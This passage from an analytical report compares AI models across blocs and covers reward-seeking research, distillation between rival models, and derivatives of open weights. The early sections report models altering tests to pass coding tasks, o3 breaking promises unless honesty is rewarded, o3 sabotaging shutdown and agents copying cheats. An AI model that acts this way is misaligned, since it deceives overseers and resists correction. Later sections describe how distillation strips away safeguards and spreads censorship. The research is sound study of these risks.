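| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
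|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had already broken the promise at nearly the same rate before it saw any of the documents, so it would be wrong to conclude that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. This is worrying because it suggests that the model was honest mainly when honesty was rewarded. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

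Højmark and colleagues also tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an American safety organisation, had trained it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that the models could pass by altering the tests, and both had learned to do so. The same kind of training increased the difference in favour of the grader in both models, but much more in the American one. Averaged over three comparisons on one feature of coding style, the difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

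Part of this contrast may come from the test, because the documents described OpenAI's graders and a Chinese model has less reason to connect those with itself. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss had absorbed the training more strongly. Kimi's result was weaker on some other tasks, and on the promise-breaking task its gaps were smaller or negative, with wide margins of error.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open American model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Perhaps Olmo had too little reinforcement learning to develop the tendency. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the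 documents didn't have their intended effect.

So far, the evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model more reward-seeking over time comes from a single run of one American model. Højmark and colleagues also list signs of reward-seeking in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check. Their paper has no results for European models.

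### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

There is a theoretical reason to expect the same tendency in other companies' models. Developers now train agents on a wide variety of tasks. Lambert estimates that there are about a million training environments and that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power overall than pretraining.

Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets 100,000 chances to earn a reward if the attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds, but only ten chances if they are spread over 100,000 kinds. A general habit, such as considering what the grader will check, can earn a reward on any of the million attempts in both cases. With the same amount of computing, more variety therefore favors general habits over specific tricks.

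Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies how such pressures make a trait more or less common during training. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, who work at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on real training runs. The framework predicts that more varied training, at a fixed amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training even if it is rare at the start.

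However, doing what the user asked for is also a general habit. It earns rewards in every environment with a good grader, so variety in training environments should help it as well. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders are flawed, for instance where a model can pass a test without doing the job. The size of the problem then depends on how carefully each company checks its graders, which could differ between two firms in the same city. Still, variety does not remove reward-seeking, because a model that is good at seeking reward scores as well as one that honestly does the job.

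If the theory is right, developers in China, the United States and Europe who scale up varied reinforcement learning will all face this pressure, whatever their values. Their models would share a weakness, though not necessarily to the same degree, even if they had no training text in common.

### Testing the two causes

Moral surveys are where shared text looks like the obvious explanation, but it fits the results less well than one might expect. If the text in each language fixed a model's morals, questions in Chinese should bring out something close to Chinese people's answers. Yet Haslett and colleagues found that they moved the answers only a little. DeepSeek's models leaned towards Americans like the rest, although the company had reported more Chinese than English text in the corpus for DeepSeek-V2. (It may have changed the mix for the later models that Haslett and colleagues tested.)

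Post-training explains more of the details, such as the models' high ratings for care. In The Economist's test, most models were more secular and keener on personal freedom than even Western populations, which is odd if they simply reflect what people write. But people who write a lot online are not typical of their countries, so web text itself may lean towards the same views.

Political tone fairly clearly comes more from shared training text than from shared training methods. GPT-4o-mini became much more positive about China when Lim and Röttger switched to Chinese, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to train it to do so. Neither cause explains refusals about Chinese politics, which depend mostly on the developer.

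The agent results are the hardest to explain by anything the developers share. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged its shutdown and Claude Opus 4 never did, although both companies use reinforcement learning heavily. In the cheating experiments, GPT-4.1 copied teammates' cheats far more often than Claude Opus 5.5, which almost certainly received more reinforcement learning. The amount of such training evidently doesn't predict a model's behaviour well, and what each company rewards and penalises must matter a lot. However, in *The Shadow Self*, agents from both countries misbehaved most when doing so saved effort. This fits the theory of reward-seeking, because a grader that checks only whether a task looks finished would reward that behaviour.

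Reward-seeking could help explain why models agree more in their survey answers than in their actions. A questionnaire looks like a test, and a model that has learned to seek reward would give the answer that graders usually favor, which is much the same in Beijing and San Francisco. During a long task, the pressure to finish might have a stronger effect on what it does. This is speculative, but researchers could check it by applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to survey answers.

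Researchers could separate the causes more directly by giving base models from all three blocs the same post-training, then giving a single base model several companies' post-training. If the answers depended mainly on the base model, shared text would be the main cause. Bhatia and colleagues did the first half of this with Llama and Qwen. Apertus would be a good European addition because its developers have published the training data as well as the weights. Researchers could count the state-media documents in its corpus, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do for GPT or Claude.

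## Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also make its model resemble a rival's by training it on the rival's answers, which is called distillation. Chinese companies and universities have done this with American models, although the two governments disagree about how much it matters. Style and reasoning transfer fairly easily, but refusals are often lost. Experiments on small models show that values can transfer too, but nobody has shown that distillation is why Chinese commercial models answer moral surveys like Americans.

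### Copying probabilities and copying text

In its classic form, distillation copies the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next piece i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them. If a teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, raising T to 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the student learns more about the options that the teacher ranked lower. Training then reduces the divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

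L = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ(T) × ln(pᵢ(T) / qᵢ(T))

The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly, and the factor T² keeps the updates about the same size at different temperatures. In one of many variants, used in *Distill to Detect* (2026), the student writes the replies and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each piece of them. This method instilled a bias with far fewer samples than training on a fixed set of the teacher's replies.

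A developer can use this method with its own models or with open weights. A customer of a closed model normally gets only text, so a rival has to fine-tune on that instead. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, use the standard loss for this. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

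The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each piece that the teacher wrote.

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou asks an American model whether it is ever right to lie to a friend, and the answer begins with "Sometimes". The table compares what the student would learn from that word alone with what it would learn from the teacher's probabilities at T = 1. Each "push" is the target probability of a word minus the student's current probability. Training raises the student's score for the word if the push is positive and lowers it if the push is negative.

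| First word | Teacher | Student | Push from the teacher's probabilities | Push from the one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Rarely | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

Training on a single answer overstates the teacher's probability of "Sometimes" by treating it as certain. If the developer asks again and the teacher begins with "Rarely", the push on the student's score for "Sometimes" is −0.20. Over many answers, the average push is 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.50, the same as from training on the teacher's probabilities. A rival that sees only text can therefore learn the same thing, but it needs more samples.

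The developer repeats this for every word of the answer and for thousands of other prompts. The same parameters produce all of the student's answers, so training it on an answer about lying to friends could also change what it writes about tax evasion.

### Anthropic's allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives figures for each company. In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators that Reuters saw, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

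| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June 2026) | agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and similar clues, and that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It also watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer use.

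The counts are less certain. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, describes them as allegations by the provider and notes that resellers also serve customers who aren't distilling. Anthropic says that at least one reseller mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests to avoid detection.

The number of exchanges also doesn't reliably show how much they affect a model. An agent may need dozens of exchanges for one task, so MiniMax's 13 million could amount to far fewer finished examples. DeepSeek reported using only about 800,000 examples in the main fine-tuning of R1, so even its 150,000 exchanges could noticeably change a model if they yielded good answers and the developer used them at that stage.

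### The US advisory and its dates

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun and Z.ai to the accused companies, bringing the total to six. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies accused all six of taking billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

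The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly used "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Several of them did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1:

| DeepSeek release | Listed teachers that had newly become available |
|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 (March 2025) | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; Claude Sonnet 4, by six days |
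| V3.1 (August 2025) | Grok 4; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, by about two weeks |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't exact product names. OpenAI's first nano model came out in April 2025, too late for the original R1.

The claim makes sense only if "R1 and V3" means the whole series of models, including later updates. Even then, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small GPT model could have been teachers for the original R1. If a study finds that the original R1 resembles Claude, none of the Claude models on the list can be the reason.

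The agencies also allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was out by 21 July. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic had switched Fable off worldwide for part of that time because of US export restrictions. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last rounds of post-training, but it could hardly have used them for most of Kimi K3's training.

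### China's reply

The day after the advisory came out, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Writing in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li objected that the advisory provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

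The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate. The American complaint is about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, whereas DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone to distil it. An American start-up that trains on R1's answers therefore has permission that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax lacked. But permission doesn't affect whether the models end up alike, because a model learns the same thing from an answer whether or not its developer had the right to use it.

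### Papers that name the teacher

Chinese researchers have described some of this work publicly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

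These papers are better evidence than the allegations that particular Chinese models were trained on American models' answers, because the developers name both the teacher and the student. They don't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants sanctions on companies that obtain answers by fraud, but he too thinks Washington overrates distillation. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

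### Style and mistaken identity

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared models from 2024 with GPT-4o. They gave each model the same requests, and a language model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each reply resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. They also measured how many pairs of adjacent words the replies shared with GPT-4o's.

| Model | Developer's bloc | Rated likeness to GPT-4o | Shared word pairs |
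|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (earlier version) | United States | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | China | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | United States | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 4.05 | 0.233 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Europe | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | United States | 3.88 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro (ByteDance) | China | 3.72 | 0.216 |
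| Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 3.63 | 0.213 |

Qwen-Max was almost as close to GPT-4o as an earlier version of GPT-4o was. Three Chinese models scored at least as high as Phi-4, whose developer, Microsoft, has named GPT-4 as a teacher of its Phi models. But Doubao, also a Chinese model, scored lower than Claude. The order also differs on the second measure, where DeepSeek-V3 scored below Mistral.

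To check the rating, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. Its score on one set of requests rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. This shows that distillation raises the score, but a high score could also come from two companies rewarding the same tidy, helpful style.

Lee and colleagues then used adversarial prompts to get models to contradict their identity. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in 25% of attempts. The rate was 7% when the team left out prompts that contained identity-related words. GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max also gave many suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none.

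Lee and colleagues treat such slips as signs of distillation, but their results suggest another cause. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B misidentified itself in 29% of attempts, more often than the Qwen 2.5 base models, although the finished Llama was the least like GPT-4o of the models in the table. The rate fell to 8% in the finished Llama and to zero in the finished Qwen models. The paper concludes that base models are more distilled, but it seems likelier that base models imitate the ChatGPT conversations on the open web and that post-training then teaches them their own names.

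American and European models also misidentify their developers. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. One from Mistral named Anthropic, and models from the American companies Arcee and Prime Intellect named DeepSeek. A model from the German firm TNG also named DeepSeek, but it may have inherited the name, because TNG builds on DeepSeek's downloaded weights. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have trained those models on Claude's outputs.

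When a model gives a rival's name as its own, the mistake is more suggestive of training on that rival's outputs if the name is uncommon on the web. Lee and colleagues noticed that Qwen-Max often referred to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the open Qwen 2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. In 2024 the web contained far more ChatGPT text than Claude text, so web pages in the training data explain the references to GPT better than the references to Claude.

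### Reasoning and its flaws

Distillers want the teacher's reasoning more than its style. According to Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, step-by-step reasoning is the most expensive ability to build and the one on which American laboratories lead most clearly. American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning from customers. Anthropic says DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning behind that answer. An explanation written afterwards may not match how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn to reason in the way the explanation describes.

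DeepSeek has shown publicly that this works well between models with different bases. It used answers from R1, a Chinese model, to train six smaller models, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama, an American model. *R1dacted* (2025) notes that the six models' reported scores in mathematics and coding were comparable to those of GPT-4o and o1-mini.

A model trained on another model's outputs can inherit its weaknesses as well as its skills. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports that distilled models that process both images and text inherited their teacher's biases and failure modes. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half of its general usefulness after training on the safety reasoning of a much smaller teacher. Inherited errors matter more than inherited phrases to a bank that wants independent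 suppliers, but neither paper measured whether errors pass between a closed American model and a Chinese commercial one.

### Refusals usually get lost

Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and there is good reason to expect this. A developer who wants coding skills asks about code, so the teacher rarely refuses, and the developer will probably discard any refusals as wasted queries. The filters that run alongside a closed model can affect the student only by blocking some of the teacher's answers.

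The experiments mostly agree that distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, doesn't pass on the teacher's caution. In Jahan and Sun's study, a student trained only on harmless medical answers gave unsafe replies to 86% of hostile prompts, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for the model it started from. The student therefore lost some of the caution it had before training. This is a weak test of what would happen with Claude, because the teacher in the study had little caution to pass on. But *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that distillation on harmless tasks weakened students' refusals in several model families. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe.

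Developers can train a student model to learn its teacher's refusals if they want to. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, and produced students that learned its safety features without refusing too much. A model from a company accused of training on a rival's outputs can also have working safeguards, whatever their source. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks.

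Political refusals can also pass from teacher to student. *R1dacted* put 10,030 sensitive prompts to the six models distilled from R1 and gives an example of one refusing. The two Llama students are better evidence of this than the Qwen students, because Alibaba could have trained the Qwen models to refuse such questions before DeepSeek used them.

### Values in ordinary task data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested directly whether values pass to a student. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 on mixtures of the two groups' answers and measured

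agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer. A model that sided with Democrats on 120 questions and with Republicans on 60 would score 0.67. Depending on the mixture, the Llama models' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

Liu and colleagues then used these models as teachers for smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. The distillation data contained ordinary tasks and no explicit opinion questions, but the smaller models still acquired the teachers' preferences. This is relevant to the comparison of blocs because the experiment included an American teacher and a Chinese base model. If a company trains its model on a rival model's answers, its model could acquire some of the rival's opinions even if the company asked only for practical help.

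Later training can remove values acquired this way, depending on the method. In the same experiments, further supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers removed an existing preference, while a common form of preference tuning on the same answers left it almost unchanged. If a Chinese developer distils Claude and then fine-tunes the resulting model on its own examples, that model may therefore keep little of Claude's outlook. The experiments used small models deliberately made partisan, so they show that training on another model's outputs can transfer values, but not how strongly it does so in commercial products.

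A teacher can also pass on preferences by judging answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examined a method that chooses examples from an existing set of preferred and rejected replies. For each pair, the method calculates how much more the teacher favours the preferred reply when it has an instruction such as "love owls":

w = [ln p(y⁺ | x, s) − ln p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [ln p(y⁺ | x) − ln p(y⁻ | x)]

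Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected replies, and s is the instruction. If the difference is 0.5 without the instruction and 2.0 with it, w is 1.5. The chosen pairs looked unrelated to the instruction, but training on them produced the behaviour it described, even in student models unrelated to the teacher, including Qwen and Llama models. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, so Claude's preferences could have influenced DeepSeek's models even if they never trained on text Claude wrote. Ordinary grading is much less concentrated, though, because nobody selects the examples to convey one trait.

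### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger way for traits to pass between models, which they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that mentioned the animal. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. When the animal was the owl, GPT-4.1 nano named it as its favourite about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards.

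If this worked between any two models, no filter could stop a Chinese student from acquiring an American teacher's hidden traits. But Cloud and colleagues found that it required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) later tested an American and a Chinese model, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions. The table shows how often the student named each animal before and after training on the other model's numbers:

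| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teaches Qwen | 2.0% → 1.2% | 10.1% → 5.2% | 8.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen teaches OLMo | 1.5% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 13.2% | 11.3% → 6.2% |

Four of the six rates fell, and the largest rise was 1.3 points. The paper concludes that the traits did not pass.

Related work explains why. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), telling a teacher model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity. The student learns a similar list during training, but that list has no particular meaning inside a model with a different base. The effect also depends on the rare positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different things. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning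 that trains only a small set of parameters added to the model. If so, it may matter even less when a company trains all of a model's parameters.

Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for any similarity between Claude and Kimi, assuming they have separate base models. The other two routes, ordinary task answers and chosen preference pairs, carried traits even to students with a different base model from the teacher, probably because the wording and the choices had a meaning that any language model could learn.

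### Losing safeguards while keeping values

A distilled model can inherit the teacher's values but lose the teacher's safeguards, because it learns from the answers that its developer collects. The teacher's outlook can affect the wording of almost any advice or explanation, while a refusal to help with a bomb appears in the training data only if someone asks about bombs and keeps the reply. A distilled model could easily share Claude's views on divorce and still answer dangerous questions that Claude would refuse.

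The teacher's answers also depend on what the developer asks for. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics. If so, Claude's answers helped make DeepSeek's models less like Claude. The number of exchanges with a teacher model is therefore a poor measure of how much the student adopted its values, or even of whether the student became more or less like it.

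### Distillation or shared text?

Two models that learned from the same web pages would also have similar values, so similarity alone can't show that one was trained on the other's outputs. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project could provide clearer evidence, because its researchers reported the teacher, the student and the amount of data. Someone could give Qwen2.5-72B moral surveys before and after it was trained on the teacher's answers, then do the same with a second copy trained on answers to the same questions from another model, such as one of Mistral's. If each copy moved towards its own teacher, distillation would have to be the cause, because both copies would have started from the same base model.

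For commercial models, the best sign of such training would be that a model resembles its alleged teacher more than it resembles other models of the same ability, especially if the two share odd mistakes that the others don't make. A resemblance to Claude would be more convincing if it first appeared in the MiniMax model from the campaign Anthropic observed than if earlier versions already had it.

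A company could get even stronger evidence of copying by making its model favour certain words in a secret pattern and then finding that pattern in a rival's model. Fedasiuk reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A published test could confirm the copying, but not that it changed the student model's values. The US agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. If companies do this, their rivals' models could learn mistakes that the teacher model doesn't make for ordinary customers.

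Existing comparisons suggest that distillation does not fully explain the likeness. All ten Chinese models in the survey study by Haslett and colleagues leaned towards Americans, including Baidu's, although Baidu is not among the six companies that the US agencies accuse of it. The agencies name no European company either, but Mistral's models also gave fairly progressive answers on social issues in the surveys that included them. Either distillation is much more widespread than anyone has alleged, or shared text and similar post-training can produce most of the likeness on their own.

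## Building on a rival's open weights

A company that builds on a rival's open weights inherits far more from the rival than one that trains on the rival's answers. Its model starts with everything the base model learned, including any political refusals. In the cases researchers have measured, further training removed many of these refusals but often left some, and compressing one retrained model brought refusals back. These measurements cover Japanese and American derivatives of Chinese models, but no European ones.

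### What a derivative model keeps

A model stores its parameters in large tables. In full fine-tuning, the developer can change every number in a table W. In LoRA, the cheaper method, the developer leaves W alone, trains two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. All the base model's parameters remain, with a small correction added to them.

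A derivative usually also keeps the base model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, each with its own learned parameters. A tokenizer made mainly for English may cut a Japanese word into many pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run in Japanese. When the Japanese company Rakuten built a model on Mistral 7B in 2024, it enlarged the vocabulary from about 32,000 pieces to 48,000, and the model had to learn the new pieces from more Japanese text.

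Gaps in the base model's knowledge are also hard to fill by fine-tuning, which mostly changes how a model answers. Developers usually fill them by continuing the pretraining on a large new body of text. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes this as the typical procedure in Japan, where companies train a Chinese base model further on Japanese web pages, Wikipedia and literature. The companies often fine-tune the model afterwards but rarely disclose how.

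Whether a derivative inherits refusals depends on which version the company downloads. Many developers release both a pretrained version and a chat version. The pretrained version has had no post-training, so it has few trained refusals to pass on. But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that refusals trained into a chat version's weights come with every copy, unlike the developer's filters. It tested ten models and found that Chinese ones were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. The gap also appeared in open-weight models, although the study could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the hosts' filters.

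A company can copy a model's design without copying its weights. In 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI used the design of Meta's Llama for its model Yi and was criticized for renaming two of the components, but it trained Yi's weights from scratch. A design specifies features such as the number and arrangement of layers and contains no opinions, so Yi could not have inherited Llama's values from the design.

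### Counting downloads and descendants

Alibaba's Qwen has the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). In August 2025, Ito and Takaguchi counted only 5,125 fine-tuned descendants of Alibaba's 333 models, which had 444 million downloads, although Alibaba's total was already said to exceed 100,000. The larger figure probably includes compressed copies and merges, which blend the parameters of several models. The most downloaded Qwen model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, had 468 merges and 115 fine-tuned versions, and accounted for nearly a quarter of all Qwen downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because automated systems often download the same one repeatedly.

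Other developers' models have spread widely too. Meta announced in March 2025 that Llama had passed a billion downloads. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Hugging Face's chief executive reported more than 500 derivatives of it, with 2.5 million downloads in total. But not every strong Chinese model is downloaded so widely. CAISI found that in its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had in the same period, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Gpt-oss therefore had more than twice R1's first-month total.

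Public projects build on foreign models as well. Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION has used bases from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Greece's Athena Research Center built Meltemi on Mistral 7B and a later model on Llama 3.1, while the Bulgarian institute INSAIT moved its BgGPT from Mistral to Google's Gemma. Poland's Bielik also began from Mistral 7B. Testing whether Bielik and Mistral make the same mistakes would therefore partly compare a model with its own derivative, so there are even fewer independent European models to study. No count of Mistral's derivatives is as detailed as the one for Qwen's.

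### American products on Chinese bases

Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the results. The chairmen examined three companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

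| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | customised Qwen models on servers in the United States | about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families in use | various; one model would take an estimated six months to replace |
| Anysphere | a Moonshot base | Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor |

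Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so little of this kind of use would show up in spending figures. Composer 2 counts as American under the definition of origin used here, and the public learned that it was built on a Chinese model only when an independent developer identified that model.

The chairmen's report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the trend to small American carriers buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The comparison seems weak on cost. DoorDash said it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and replacing software requires no work on radio towers. The chairmen's claim that a renamed model is harder to trace than a radio is more convincing.

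They also argue that a company that adopts a model brings in its developers' priorities and assumptions. But heavy use alone does not show that this happens. An assistant that handles late check-ins seldom has to take a position on human rights, and customisation may have removed the base model's positions. To find out, researchers have to compare customised models with their base models.

### From Llama to DeepSeek to Perplexity

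Other companies have built on the six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Two branches of the family look like this:

| Base | DeepSeek's version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, United States) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1 1776 70B (Perplexity, United States) |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters (Alibaba, China) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | a Japanese version (Lightblue, Japan) |

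In the first branch, a Chinese company retrained an American model, and an American company then retrained the result. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared all three models using an automated search. Each model named topics it might avoid, then received six requests about each topic. A topic counted as forbidden if the model failed at least three of the six.

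Meta's Llama refused none of the topic groups that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Taiwan, protests and censorship, while DeepSeek's version of Llama refused all of them. The refusals therefore came from DeepSeek's further training. A company that chooses a model because it was built on an American one could easily miss this change.

*R1dacted* found far less censorship in the same DeepSeek model. R1 itself had censored all 10,030 of the paper's test questions, which came mostly from Reddit and Twitter. The Llama-based 70B model censored 0.15% of them, and the other five distilled models censored between 0.25% and 0.30%. Rager and colleagues were searching for refusals, so they may have found some that ordinary questions rarely trigger. That may not explain the whole difference, since both studies covered topics such as Taiwan. Still, someone using the distilled model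 for everyday questions would probably see much less censorship than Rager and colleagues' list suggests.

A model can learn to censor from very few examples. R1dacted added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. With 10 such answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%, and some of the censorship spread to other sensitive topics. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed the censorship. But 30 answers made up about 3% of the dataset. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on a set roughly 800 times as large, and the experiment does not show that 30 censored answers in a set that size would have the same effect.

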